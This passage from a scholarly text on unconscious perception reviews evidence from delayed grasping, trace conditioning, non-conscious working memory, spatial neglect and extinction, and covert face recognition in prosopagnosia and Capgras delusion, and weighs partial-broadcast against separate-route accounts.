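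Brain activity does not show an abrupt switch between immediate and delayed action either. In monkeys, some parietal neurons involved in reaching and eye movements stay active for several seconds while the animal remembers a target. Christophel and his colleagues used activity in the human posterior parietal cortex to identify which stimulus a person had seen several seconds earlier. Two other imaging studies, by Himmelbach's team and Fiehler's team, found strong dorsal activity during both immediate and delayed actions.

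The ventral stream may still be necessary after a delay. Singhal and his colleagues had people grasp in complete darkness and found that the lateral occipital area, which is destroyed in DF, became active again around the time of the delayed movement. This suggested a revised theory in which the dorsal stream still guides a delayed grasp but needs help from the ventral stream. Schenk and Hesse object that the signal in this kind of scan lags several seconds behind neural activity, which makes the timing uncertain. They add that the same area takes part in immediate grasps.

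Cohen and her colleagues tried to settle the question by disrupting each area with magnetic pulses. Pulses over a dorsal grasping area affected both immediate and delayed grasps, while those over the lateral occipital area affected only delayed ones. Milner treats this as strong support for his theory. But Schenk and Hesse note that the pulses changed only the speed and timing of the hand's opening, and had no significant effect on how wide it opened, which should change if the brain has lost information about the object's size.

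### Conditioning across a gap

Learning also provides evidence that memory across a gap needs consciousness. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone. In *delay conditioning*, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In *trace conditioning*, there is a short silence between the tone and the puff.

In *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998), Robert Clark and Larry Squire had volunteers watch a silent film while hearing two sounds, only one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards, they asked the volunteers what they had noticed. When the sound and puff overlapped, volunteers learned to blink at the right sound even if they hadn't worked out the connection. When a gap of half a second or a second separated the two, only those who had worked it out learned to do so. Patients with amnesia from damage to the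 hippocampus, which is essential for forming conscious memories, learned when there was no gap but not when there was one.

This fits the workspace claim, but the experiment tests something different from DF's delayed grasp. All the volunteers heard the sounds, though some did not know how the sounds and puffs were related. The experiment therefore cannot show that an unheard sound would fade during the gap. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks (2002) also questioned whether awareness tests given after training, as this one was, detect everything people were aware of while they learned.

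Tristan Bekinschtein and his colleagues (2009) later found signs of trace conditioning in some patients who were diagnosed as vegetative and showed no outward sign of awareness. Either these patients had some hidden awareness or trace conditioning can happen without it. To tell which, we would need another way to determine whether they were conscious.

### Working memory for things people say they did not see

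David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto (2011) tested memory for unseen stimuli more directly in *Working memory without consciousness*. They briefly flashed a patch of slanted stripes and masked it. Seconds later, a clearly visible patch appeared, and people said which way it was tilted compared with the first. Even when people said they had not seen the first patch at all, they were right more often than expected by chance.

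The criterion problem from blindsight also applies here, because someone who says "not seen" may have had a faint impression and remembered it in the ordinary way. Timo Stein, Daniel Kaiser and Guido Hesselmann (2016) raised this worry in *Can working memory be non-conscious?*. They also raised one that is harder to deal with, that people may guess as soon as the flash has gone and then consciously remember the guess. The workspace would then hold the information during the delay, although the flash itself had never entered it.

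In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Darinka Trübutschek and her colleagues (2017) asked people to say where a faint, masked square had appeared, up to four seconds after it had gone. People did better than chance even when they reported not seeing it. To check whether they were consciously remembering a guess, the researchers looked at brain rhythms that usually weaken when someone keeps something in mind. These rhythms weakened for much of the delay when people had seen the square. The researchers did not find this lasting change when people had not seen it, which counts against a consciously held guess. They proposed that the location was stored in brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons, which would not require continuous activity.

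In *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory* (2019), the same group gave people a harder task, which was to mentally rotate the remembered location and report the new one. People performed above chance even for squares they said they had not seen, but this time their brain rhythms showed the change associated with conscious memory. The researchers concluded that information can be stored without consciousness but has to become active again, probably as a conscious guess, before a person can manipulate it.

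This claim is weaker than the one Dehaene and Naccache made in 2001. If connections between neurons can hold an unseen location for several seconds, DB's accurate pointing after four seconds does not show that the location entered his workspace. Fading does not show that information stayed outside the workspace either, because people also forget details of things they saw clearly. DF and SJ's loss of width information after a delay fits a separate route with little or no memory, but DF's result may be due as much to having no block to grasp as to having to remember one. In a better test, patients would do something new with the information after the delay, such as pointing to the mirror image of the place where an unseen target had appeared. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the patient had made a guess at the start and consciously remembered it.

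## Neglect and extinction: stimuli that are processed but not noticed

DF and people with blindsight have lost parts of the brain that process what they see. In *neglect*, those parts can be intact, but the person fails to notice or respond to things on one side, usually the left after damage to the right half of the brain. People with neglect may eat only the food on the right of the plate, shave half of the face or put only one arm into a coat. Many do not realise that anything is wrong. *Advancements in brain-computer interfaces for the rehabilitation of unilateral spatial neglect* (2024) estimates that about half of people who survive a right-hemisphere stroke have neglect.

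Some patients also have hemianopia, but neglect can occur without it. *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Effects on Neglect* describes six patients with long-standing left neglect who had complete visual fields and whose strokes had spared V1 and neighbouring V2. Hemianopia stops at the vertical line through the centre of gaze, whereas neglect varies gradually across space. According to *Spatial neglect* (2015), a clinical review, a patient can miss the left of two objects even when both are on the right.

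In *extinction*, a patient notices something on the left when it appears alone but misses it when something else appears on the right at the same time. *Visuospatial Neglect* (2019) puts the frequency of extinction at 24% of patients with right-hemisphere damage. Extinction and neglect often occur together, but either can occur alone. *Virtual reality tasks with eye tracking for mild spatial neglect assessment* (2024) illustrates the size of the effect in five patients with neglect. The median patient detected all 16 of the targets that appeared alone on the left, but only 12 of the 16 pairs. Two of the five missed nothing in the pairs, and the others missed between 4 and 13 targets.

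A patient with extinction can report a picture on one trial and fail to report the same picture in the same place on the next, a comparison that blindsight and DF's agnosia do not allow. A destroyed visual area or a broken link to speech therefore cannot fully explain the failure.

### The remembered square

In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients with left neglect to describe from memory the cathedral square in Milan, which they knew well. When the patients imagined facing the cathedral from across the square, they mostly named buildings on their right. When they imagined looking back from the cathedral steps, they named buildings they had left out before instead of the ones they had already named.

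The patients therefore remembered both sides of the square and could talk about both, but which buildings they mentioned depended on the viewpoint they imagined. No signal from the eyes was involved, so a fault in early vision cannot explain the omissions. However, some people neglect the left side of mental images but not of the space around them, and some fail one standard test of neglect and pass another (Crespi et al., 2026), so "neglect" probably covers several faults.

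### The burning house

The best-known evidence that neglected things still affect people comes from a woman whom John Marshall and Peter Halligan described in 1988. They showed her two drawings of a house that were identical except that flames were coming out of the left side of one. She said the houses were the same. *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that she consistently chose the one without flames when they asked which she would rather live in.

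Not all patients have behaved like her. In 1990 Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi found some who consistently preferred the burning house. Manning and Kartsounis describe a man with left neglect who took the same test. They suggest that the false reasons patients give for their choices reflect how much they picked up about the left side. So a patient might sense a difference between the drawings without having any information about fire.

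In *Burning houses revisited*, Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered version of the burning-house experiment with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. Some pairs contained a burning picture, and others contained a picture with harmless shading on one side. Only one patient reliably preferred the intact pictures while reporting that the pictures in each pair were identical, and that patient did not have neglect. With adjusted criteria, the researchers found five more, one of whom showed signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones.

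The woman in 1988 may well have responded to something on the left that she did not report, but her choice is poor evidence that she had unconsciously understood that the house was on fire. A dislike of pictures with something extra on one side would produce the same choice. The effect is also rare, and among 54 people tested, one or two could show it by chance.

### Same or different

Patients' odd preferences have less influence on their answers in a comparison task. In *Information processing of visual stimuli in an 'extinguished' field*, Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga (1979) showed patients with right parieto-occipital damage two stimuli at once, one on each side. The patients often could not name the left stimulus, and sometimes denied that it had appeared, but they could say accurately whether the two were the same.

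Martha Farah and her colleagues objected in 1991 that this judgement needs less information than naming does. If there is an apple on the right and a comb on the left, someone who gets only a vague impression of something long and thin on the left can tell that it is not another apple, but cannot name it. Farah's team produced the same pattern in healthy people by degrading the left side of the display. When they gave patients a choice of two answers for the left item, so that identifying it needed no more detail than comparing it, the patients no longer did better at comparing.

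Two later findings limit the objection without removing it. Berti, Allport and colleagues (1992), in *Levels of processing for visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field*, tested EM, who had extinction after surgeons removed her right temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. She could judge whether two objects had the same name even when the photographs showed one object from different viewpoints or two different-looking examples of the same kind of object. She could not have done this just by matching simple features, but a partial impression of what kind of object was on the left might have been enough, while still leaving her unable to name it.

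The other finding comes from Mieke Verfaellie and her colleagues (1995), who compared the two tasks in people with neglect. Esterman, McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues report in *Aware and Unaware Perception in Hemispatial Neglect* that some of those patients could match the left picture to the right one but performed at chance when they had to pick the left picture out of two shown in the middle of the screen. Others did equally well on both tasks, as Farah would expect, so her explanation may be right for only some patients.

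### Meanings and names

In priming experiments, researchers measure how a stimulus on the left affects a person's response to something else, instead of asking about the left stimulus. In 1992 Anna Berti and Giacomo Rizzolatti had people with neglect sort pictures on their right into animals and fruits by pressing one of two keys. The participants responded faster when an unreported picture on the left belonged to the same category, even if it showed a different animal or fruit.

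Regina McGlinchey-Berroth and her colleagues (1993) showed patients a picture on one side, then a string of letters in the middle, and asked whether the letters made a word. In an example from *Seeing without a Scene* (2024), a picture of a baseball makes it easier to recognise the word "bat". Pictures on the left helped patients recognise related words as much as pictures on the right did. But when asked which of two pictures had just appeared on the left, the patients performed at chance. They only had to choose, so their failure is less likely to be explained by a strict criterion for saying "I saw it".

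Written words can have the same effect. *Studies on semantic priming effects in right hemisphere stroke* describes an experiment by Elisabetta Làdavas and her colleagues (1993) with a 63-year-old patient. A word appeared in the neglected field for a fifth of a second, and the patient then recognised a word on the right faster if the two words were related, like "dog" and "cat".

Esterman and colleagues tried to measure conscious and unconscious influences separately in 10 people with neglect and 14 healthy people. They flashed a picture on one side and a meaningless jumble on the other for a fifth of a second, then showed the first two letters of a word, such as "tr". In one session, participants had to complete the word with the picture's name, and in the other with any name except that one. The table shows how often they gave the picture's name.

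| Group and instruction | Picture on the left | Picture on the right | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect, use the name | 32% | 75% | 9% |
| Neglect, avoid the name | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| Healthy, use the name | 91% | 88% | 10% |
| Healthy, avoid the name | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Let A be the chance that someone is aware of the picture, and U the chance that it influences them whether or not they are aware of it. When told to use the name, they give it if they are aware of the picture, or if they are unaware but influenced by it:

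use = A + U(1 − A)

When told to avoid it, they give it only if they are influenced and unaware:

avoid = U(1 − A)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A, and U is then avoid ÷ (1 − A). For pictures on the patients' left, A is about 0.13 and U about 0.22. Only U was significantly above zero, so Esterman and colleagues concluded that the patients had some unconscious perception of the left pictures but no awareness of them.

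The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Awareness varied widely among the ten patients, so the study could easily have missed a modest amount of it. U also includes lucky guesses, and would be about 7% rather than zero if the pictures had no influence. The fairer test compares 19% with 7%, and that difference is only narrowly significant. Patients also gave the forbidden name on 16% of trials when the picture was on their good side. Several had frontal damage, so some errors may have come from trouble suppressing a name they knew they should avoid.

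Even so, some information about the left pictures seems to have reached the systems that find and produce words, just as the stripes GY was told to avoid still biased his answers towards them. The patients could not use this information to follow the instruction.

### Reaching past obstacles

Robert McIntosh and his colleagues (2004) tested whether people with neglect take account of objects on the left when reaching. The patients reached between two upright cylinders to touch a strip 25 centimetres away. The cylinders were at least 16 centimetres apart, so a collision was unlikely, but *Optic ataxia as a model* reports that patients with neglect shifted their reach slightly when a cylinder moved, as healthy people do. McIntosh's group also found that the hand of VE, a man with extinction, veered away from an obstacle on the left whether or not he reported it.

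This ability does not extend to every obstacle. In *Perceptual and locomotor factors affect obstacle avoidance in persons with visuospatial neglect*, Aravind and Lamontagne (2014) had 12 people with neglect walk through a virtual room while obstacles moved towards them. Eight collided with obstacles that came from the neglected side or from straight ahead. People walking towards a moving obstacle have to notice it early and change course, whereas the reaching task needed only a small adjustment to a planned movement.

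The dorsal stream probably provides this adjustment in neglect too, since DF makes the same adjustment without a working ventral stream and people with optic ataxia do not make it. Priming by the meaning of a picture must depend on something else, most likely the ventral stream. Unnoticed information on the left can therefore influence behaviour through at least two pathways, so we learn little about how one effect arises by demonstrating another.

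### What the brain does with an unnoticed face

Brain scans show that unnoticed pictures can still activate the visual system. Rees and colleagues (2000), in *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere*, studied GK, a man with damage to the right inferior parietal lobe. They showed him faces or houses on the left, the right or both sides, and he pressed a button to say where he had seen something. When pictures appeared on both sides, he usually reported only the right one. The researchers compared the trials in which he did this with trials that had only a right-hand picture. GK gave the same answer in both cases, so any difference in brain activity had to come from the picture he had missed.

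That picture activated V1 and neighbouring visual areas in the damaged hemisphere, in much the same places and with the same timing as a left-hand picture shown alone. Missed faces also produced more activity than missed houses in a part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responds strongly to faces. This effect was weak at first, but Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues found it more robustly in a second experiment with GK. In later work, described in *Neural correlates of consciousness* (2013), the left amygdala responded differently to fearful and neutral faces even when the patient had not noticed them.

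By the second experiment, GK had recovered enough to miss the left picture in only 28% of pairs, so the researchers could compare trials on which he noticed it with trials on which he did not. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates* (Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues, 2001) compares his results with those of CW, who missed the left face in 68% of pairs. When either patient noticed the left picture, activity was higher in visual areas of the damaged hemisphere and in parietal and frontal areas of the intact one. In CW, activity in the visual areas also correlated more closely with activity in the left frontal and parietal areas on these trials.

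Workspace theory predicts something like this pattern, in which processing stays local on missed trials and spreads to distant areas on noticed ones. But the patients also gave a different answer when they noticed the left picture, so some of the extra frontal and parietal activity may reflect choosing and giving that answer.

The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that activity in the ventral stream might be enough for conscious vision, which Driver and colleagues attribute to Milner and Goodale's 1995 book. GK's ventral stream could respond differently to a face and a house without his noticing either. DF's case suggests that people need the ventral stream to be aware of an object's shape, but GK's suggests that activity there is not enough on its own.

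### Restoring the missing report

Extinction looks like a clear example of preconscious information, kept out of the workspace only because attention is elsewhere. When the right-hand stimulus is removed, the patient reports the left one. Something similar happens in neglect. When patients cross out lines on a page, they stop after the ones on the right. *Unconscious mental imagery* (2020) describes a version in which they erase the lines instead. As the right side of the page empties, they move on to the left and eventually erase everything.

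Extinction depends on what the competing stimulus is, as well as on whether there is one. A patient may miss a coin on the left when the competitor is another coin, but report a key there. Driver and colleagues note that extinction is less common when the two stimuli form a single figure, and *Seeing without a Scene* reports that patients miss fewer spiders than neutral things. The visual system must therefore have analysed the spider to some degree before the patient noticed it.

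Experimenters can also restore awareness without changing the display. Michael Posner and his colleagues found in 1984 that people with parietal damage detected a target on the left almost normally if a cue had drawn their attention there, but had much more trouble if the cue had drawn it to the right. In 1998 Ian Robertson's group found that patients with neglect became aware of an event on the left half a second later, on average, than one on the right. A warning sound removed the delay, even when the sound came from the right.

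Cues provide better evidence than removing a competing stimulus, because removal might help by strengthening a weak signal. A sound doesn't change the light that reaches the eye, so if a sound makes a patient aware of something on the left, a working path from that stimulus to report must already exist.

The brain's earliest responses fit the preconscious category less well, because responses to missed and seen stimuli begin to differ sooner in extinction than in the attentional blink. Driver and colleagues describe three patients in whom electrodes over the damaged hemisphere picked up a smaller early response, or none, when the patient missed the left stimulus. In one of them, GK, early responses to pictures on the left were delayed and weak even when a picture appeared alone and he saw it. The parietal damage may reduce the support that visual areas normally get from attention, so that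 the response to a stimulus on the left is weaker from the start. The stimulus would then be preconscious in the sense that attention can bring it to awareness, but the early response to it would be weaker than the response to words that healthy people miss in the attentional blink.

How far the brain analyses a missed stimulus also varies in healthy people. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* (2024) measured the N400, a brain response that shrinks when a picture is related in meaning to an earlier one. A scene of a doghouse, for example, reduced the response to a later picture of a dog, but only if people could identify the doghouse. Scenes missed during the attentional blink had no measurable effect. In neglect, however, unnoticed pictures primed related words, so being preconscious does not by itself determine whether information reaches the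 systems that process meaning.

### Damaged connections

Many researchers now attribute neglect to broken connections between brain regions as much as to the loss of any one region. *Splenial Callosal Disconnection in Right Hemianopic Patients Induces Right Visual-Spatial Neglect* (2022) names the long fibre bundles linking the parietal and frontal lobes, which strokes of the right middle cerebral artery often damage. Strokes deep in the brain can also cause neglect. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* (2025) found no convincing evidence that this happens because the deep structures lose contact with the cortex. Damage to nearby fibres that connect one part of the cortex to another was a more likely cause. The researchers estimated the disconnection from maps of healthy brains, not from scans of the patients' own fibres, and their samples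 were small.

Surgeons can test part of this account by stimulating the brains of awake patients. In *Convergent causal mapping unravels distinct frontal networks for visuospatial selective attention* (2025), patients searched for targets among distractors during surgery to remove tumours. Stimulating a region near the midline of the right frontal lobe made them briefly miss targets on the left, and damage to the same region and the fibres beneath it was linked to neglect. Stimulating the white matter in the left frontal lobe did not disrupt the search.

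On Dehaene's classification, neglected information is *disconnected* rather than preconscious if a shift of attention cannot make it conscious. Broken connections could have this effect, depending on what the damaged fibres carry. Some may carry signals that direct attention to the left. Losing those would leave the picture's own path to the workspace intact but rarely used, and a cue or a warning sound could make up for the loss. The search task is consistent with this possibility, since it tests how people look for things and not what happens to a picture they have failed to notice.

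Other fibres may carry the visual information itself. The 2022 paper describes patients with left-hemisphere damage who were blind in the right half of the visual field and also neglected the right. When they turn to look at something on the right, its image can fall in the intact left half of the field, but the signal then arrives in the right hemisphere. To reach parietal and frontal areas on the left, it has to cross the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, and in these patients the part that carries visual signals was also damaged. Cues should help them less than they helped Posner's patients, because directing attention to a signal cannot get it across the damaged fibres.

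## Covert face recognition in people who cannot identify faces

People with neglect can often report a picture once something draws their attention to it, but people with *prosopagnosia* can look carefully at a face, see that it is a face, and still not know whose it is. Many can recognise the same person by voice and remember who that person is, so they have not simply forgotten the person.

Acquired prosopagnosia follows a brain injury, usually on the right or both sides, in the lower part of the occipital and temporal lobes. The loss can be very specific. *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition* describes PS, a Swiss woman who injured her head in 1992 and whose only lasting problem is that she cannot recognise people by their faces. Davies-Thompson, Pancaroglu and Barton (2014), in *Acquired prosopagnosia*, distinguish an apperceptive form, in which people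 cannot perceive the structure of a face accurately, from an associative form, in which they perceive it fairly well but cannot match it to a memory. Most patients have some of both problems.

*Developmental* prosopagnosia is lifelong and occurs without visible brain injury. *The hidden identity of faces* (Wegrzyn, Garlichs and colleagues, 2019) describes J, a 30-year-old woman who says she cannot recognise her parents, her husband or herself in the mirror.

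In the 1980s researchers found that some people with acquired prosopagnosia react differently to faces they used to know than to strangers' faces, although every face seems unfamiliar to them. These reactions are called *covert recognition*.

### Evidence from skin responses and names

A person's skin conducts electricity slightly better when sweat rises in its ducts, even without visible sweating. According to Ellis and Lewis (2001), this response peaks one to five seconds after a face appears and is much larger for a familiar face than for a stranger's.

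Russell Bauer (1984) used the skin response in a test borrowed from lie detection. His patient, LF, looked at a familiar face while listening to five names. LF's skin response was largest for the correct name about 60% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, but he could not pick out the correct name. The following year, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio reported that two other patients had larger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. That difference requires only some sign that a face is familiar, whereas responding most to the correct name requires information about whose face it is.

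Edward de Haan, Andrew Young and Freda Newcombe (1987) found covert recognition in the behaviour of PH, a young man with acquired prosopagnosia. In one task he had to decide quickly whether a printed name belonged to someone in a given category, such as politicians, while ignoring a face shown with it. Like healthy people, he was slowest when the face belonged to someone from a different category. In another task he learned more face-name pairs when the name belonged to the face than when it belonged to someone else.

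PH did badly when asked to judge faces directly. *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition* (Stone and Valentine, 2003) reports that he chose the familiar face from a pair 51% of the time, and correctly chose which of two faces was a politician's rather than a television personality's 56% of the time. Neither score differs reliably from chance. As with DF's wrong choices, a strict criterion for reporting cannot explain these failures.

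Such failures may not be complete, however. Stone and Valentine collected the scores of ten severely affected patients who had chosen between a familiar and an unfamiliar face. Nine scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and the average was 55.5%. That average is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that patients could not do worse than guess. The highest scorer, NR, was right 75% of the time, and without him the average is about 53%.

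Greve and Bauer (1990) showed a patient some strangers' faces, then paired each with a new one. Asked which face he had seen before, he was right 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Asked which he preferred, he chose the face he had seen on about 70% of trials, a score that a slight preference might be enough to produce. People tend to like things they have met before, so his earlier exposure seems to have influenced what he liked without giving him any sense of having seen the face.

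Not everyone with prosopagnosia shows covert recognition. A patient known as MS, who also had trouble recognising objects, showed no sign of it in the tests that PH passed. Any explanation of covert recognition has to account for why PH showed it and MS did not.

### Burton's model: signals below a threshold

The first explanation was that the part of the brain that recognises faces still worked normally in these patients but was disconnected from whatever makes recognition conscious. Two computer models suggested that covert recognition could be explained without such a disconnection.

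Burton, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding covert recognition*, used a network in which each unit stands for one thing. A *face recognition unit* becomes active when any recognisable view of one person's face appears. It sends activation to a *person identity node*, which also receives activation from that person's name or voice. The node connects to units for facts about the person, such as "politician". A face seems familiar only if the identity node's activation passes a threshold.

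To simulate PH, the researchers left the face recognition units alone and weakened their connections to the identity nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for recognition is 10 and a face now raises the right node only to 6. The model does not recognise the face, but if that person's name appears next, the name has to add only 4 instead of 10, so the model responds to it sooner. The weak activation also spreads to the fact units and from there to the nodes for related people, so one royal's face can speed up the response to another royal's name. If the name belongs to a pop star and the face to a politician, some activation reaches "politician" and competes with the correct answer.

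MS fits the model if his injury had damaged the face recognition units themselves, leaving little activation to pass on.

Healthy people show something similar. *Covert face recognition in neurologically intact participants* found that people recognised a famous name faster after seeing that person's face, even when the face had appeared too briefly to recognise. But seeing a face helped them recognise the same person's face later only if they had recognised it the first time.

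### Farah's model: a damaged network

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, put the damage earlier, in visual processing. Their network represents a face, a name and a set of facts each as a pattern of activity across many units, with no single unit for a person. It learns to produce the other two patterns when it receives one of them. Information about a person is spread over the strengths of many connections.

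The researchers then damaged the visual part. A familiar face produced a distorted pattern, and the network usually failed to produce the right name. The surviving connections still partly suited the old pairs of faces and names, so relearning a true pair needed smaller changes than learning a false one. The distorted pattern also resembled the original enough to push the network towards the person's occupation, which affected how quickly it classified a name.

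Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, used this to question researchers' common assumption that an injury removes one component of the mind and leaves the others working as before. If the brain works more like her network, a patient who passes one test and fails another may have a single damaged system, and the two tests may differ only in how much they require of it.

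This matters for the choice between partial broadcast and a separate route. In both models, a face affects naming and priming through largely the same connections, but naming needs a stronger or more accurate signal. Every consumer is still linked to the others, and none has its own source of information. In Dehaene's terms the information would be subliminal, because the injury keeps the signal weak however long the patient looks at the face.

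### What would tell the two models apart

Farah's model predicts that people with covert recognition will always have some trouble perceiving faces, whereas Burton's model is compatible with normal face perception. A patient with intact face perception and clear covert recognition would therefore support Burton's model over Farah's.

Maria Bobes and her colleagues (2003) thought they had found a case of covert face recognition in their patient, FE. He or she saw two photographs of strangers, one after the other, with different expressions, and could not say whether they showed the same person. FE's brain responses nevertheless distinguished matching from mismatching pairs as early as healthy people's did. Stone and Valentine were not convinced, because the second photograph followed the first immediately, so FE did not need to have formed a lasting record of the face, and because one of FE's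 early brain responses to faces was larger than normal.

Davies-Thompson and colleagues know of no patient who finds all faces unfamiliar but can still perceive faces and imagine them from memory normally. This makes a pure disconnection look less likely, but it does not refute Burton's model. Imagining a face may require activation to travel back from the identity node to the face recognition unit, and an injury that weakens the connection in one direction could easily weaken it in the other.

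The forced-choice scores are a problem for both models. If patients really can pick out familiar faces slightly better than chance, something must be able to use activation below the threshold, but Burton's model explicitly rules that out. Farah's network could in principle detect familiarity from how quickly it settles into a stable pattern, but Stone and Valentine point out that it settles about equally fast for known and unknown faces at levels of damage where it still shows other kinds of covert recognition.

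In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton (1999) tested the two models further and concluded that Farah's could reproduce only the findings it had been built to explain, while Burton's could usually reproduce new ones too. They were comparing a rival model with their own, and Farah's side replied. In Burton and Young's *Simulation and explanation*, the two sides still disagreed about what needed modelling and how to explain the patients who suddenly recovered the ability to name faces.

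### Provoked overt recognition

Justine Sergent and Michel Poncet (1990) reported the first such recovery in a woman known as PV. They showed her eight famous faces together, and she could not name any. They then told her that all eight people had the same profession. PV said they were politicians, named seven of them and gave biographical details about the eighth. She said these were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years.

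She went on to name all eight faces in a set of actors, but none of the singers or television personalities. When Sergent and Poncet then showed her the faces one at a time, she recognised none of them, including those she had just named. Knowing that someone is a politician is not enough to tell which politician it is, so she must have been using information from the faces.

PH's recovery was more limited. *Face processing improvements in prosopagnosia* reports that when experimenters told him the profession for each of six sets of faces, he improved on only one set, a closely related group of actors. He could still name those faces shortly afterwards but recognised none two months later.

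*Understanding provoked overt recognition in prosopagnosia* (2001) simulated the effect with Burton's model. In the invented numbers above, each politician's face raises its own identity node to 6. All eight nodes send activation to "politician", which sends some back. If this adds 5, the eight nodes reach 11 and pass the threshold, while politicians whose faces are absent reach only 5. A face shown alone lacks the support of the others. However, PV also needed the experimenter's hint, which did not name the profession, so the model needs a way for a general remark about a shared job to strengthen one particular fact unit.

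Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, showed a patient several photographs of the same person together. The patient, Herschel, had two strokes in 2008. In brain scans, his face-selective areas still responded to faces, but more weakly than other people's. He first looked at six photographs each of ten famous people and ten strangers, one at a time, and later at each person's six photographs together. If he had recognised a photograph on its own, the experimenters replaced it in the group.

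In the first session, he could not recognise six of the famous people from any single photograph, but he identified three of them (King Charles, Paul McCartney and the politician Priti Patel) from a group of photographs of the same person. In a second session five weeks later, he did this only for McCartney. He never claimed to recognise a stranger.

With six photographs, Herschel also had six chances to notice a telling detail, and his recognition varied a good deal from one session to the next. If that fully explained his better results with groups, he should sometimes have recognised a single photograph of someone and then failed with the group, which never happened. But the two methods gave different results in only four cases, and all four would favour the group by chance about one time in 16. He could also look at the groups for as long as he liked, whereas each single photograph disappeared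 after three seconds.

Even so, PV's ability to name faces after a hint is hard to explain if her injury had cut face recognition off from speech, since a hint cannot repair a severed connection. It is easier to explain if the connection is weak but sometimes carries enough activation. The recovery is too brief and unreliable to have helped as a treatment.

### Capgras delusion

People with *Capgras delusion* believe that someone they know, often a partner or parent, has been replaced by an impostor. Ellis and Lewis describe a British teacher who, after a car crash, insisted that his wife had died in it and that the woman living with him was someone else. Such patients recognise the face but deny that it belongs to the person they know.

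In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras delusion is the reverse of prosopagnosia with covert recognition. A patient who recognises a face but lacks the usual emotional response to it may conclude that the person in front of them is a double. Ellis and Young predicted that these patients' skin conductance responses would be no larger for familiar faces than for strangers' faces.

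Ellis and his colleagues tested this in 1997 on five psychiatric patients with Capgras delusion, five without it and five healthy people. Only the patients with the delusion failed to show a larger skin response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Their skin responded normally to a loud tone, so the response itself still worked. William Hirstein and Vilayanur Ramachandran also found no larger response to familiar faces in a man who thought his parents were impostors. He had no such doubts when he spoke to them on the telephone.

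The reversal is not exact, because one form of covert recognition can be lost while another remains. BP, a woman with the delusion, showed no difference in her skin responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces, but faces affected her speed in judging names just as they do in healthy people. LF had shown both effects. Ellis and Lewis therefore favour a model by Nora Breen and her colleagues in which the brain recognises a face once, in the ventral stream, and the signal then divides. One branch leads to facts about the person and the other to an emotional response, probably through the amygdala. Damage to the first branch could leave someone like LF unable to identify a face that still produces a skin response.

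Bauer had proposed two routes that split at an earlier stage, with a dorsal one detecting a face's emotional significance. Breen's group objected that the dorsal stream guides actions and is not known to recognise faces. Davies-Thompson and colleagues add that covert priming is stronger in patients who have kept more of their ordinary face recognition, as expected if both depend on a single damaged system. But this provides little evidence about skin responses, which BP's case suggests depend on a different branch.

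A missing emotional response does not produce the delusion by itself. People with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes can also lack the normal difference in skin response, but they do not think their relatives are impostors. Ellis and Lewis suggest that people with Capgras delusion may also have a fault in how they explain unusual experiences to themselves. The other half of the proposed reversal, that these patients recognise everyone else normally, is also uncertain. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* warns that researchers have too readily inferred this from relatives' accounts, without testing the patients.

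### Developmental cases and brain recordings

People with developmental prosopagnosia have never recognised faces well, so an injury cannot have cut off a system that once worked. Rivolta (2012), in *Covert face recognition in congenital prosopagnosia*, tested eleven such people. They showed covert recognition when they had to choose which face was familiar, but not in a priming task. PH showed almost the opposite pattern, with normal priming and choices close to chance. A single scale from weak to strong recognition would not easily explain both results, although the tests differed in detail and may not have been equally sensitive.

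Brain recordings can show how far the brain processes a face that the person does not recognise. About a quarter of a second after a familiar face appears, electrodes over the back and side of the head pick up a response called the N250, which researchers take as a sign that the face has matched a visual memory. A later response, the P600f, accompanies conscious recognition. *The Neural Correlates of Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a review of 25 years of research, describes a 2012 experiment by Martin Eimer and his colleagues with 12 people who had developmental prosopagnosia. Famous faces they failed to recognise produced an N250 in six of them, but 11 of the 12 showed no P600f.

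In those six people, the brain seems to have matched the face to a memory without the later activity that normally goes with knowing who it is. Workspace theory predicts this for information that never caused ignition. But a late response may also reflect the decision that a face is familiar, which these people never made. In a 2015 experiment, ten others had to find a target face, and both responses appeared later than usual, which suggests that their recognition was slow rather than blocked.

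The stages do not always fail in that order. *Face Recognition Deficits in a Patient With Alzheimer's Disease* reports on a woman, MCG, whose N250, the usual sign that a face has matched a visual memory, did not differ between the faces she saw. Her N400, a response linked to meaning, did differ, although she could not say who the people were. If her recordings are typical of her condition, facts about a person can become active without the usual sign of a visual match. Neither the Burton nor the Farah model was built to explain this.

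## Partial broadcast or a separate route: the cases compared

People with blindsight, visual form agnosia, neglect and prosopagnosia can all respond to information they do not report, but not all in the same ways. The table compares which processes use the information in each case. It also includes healthy people grasping an object under a size illusion, because their grip may follow the object's true size while their reports follow the illusion.

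| Consumer | Blindsight | Visual form agnosia (DF) | Healthy grasping under an illusion | Neglect and extinction | Covert face recognition |
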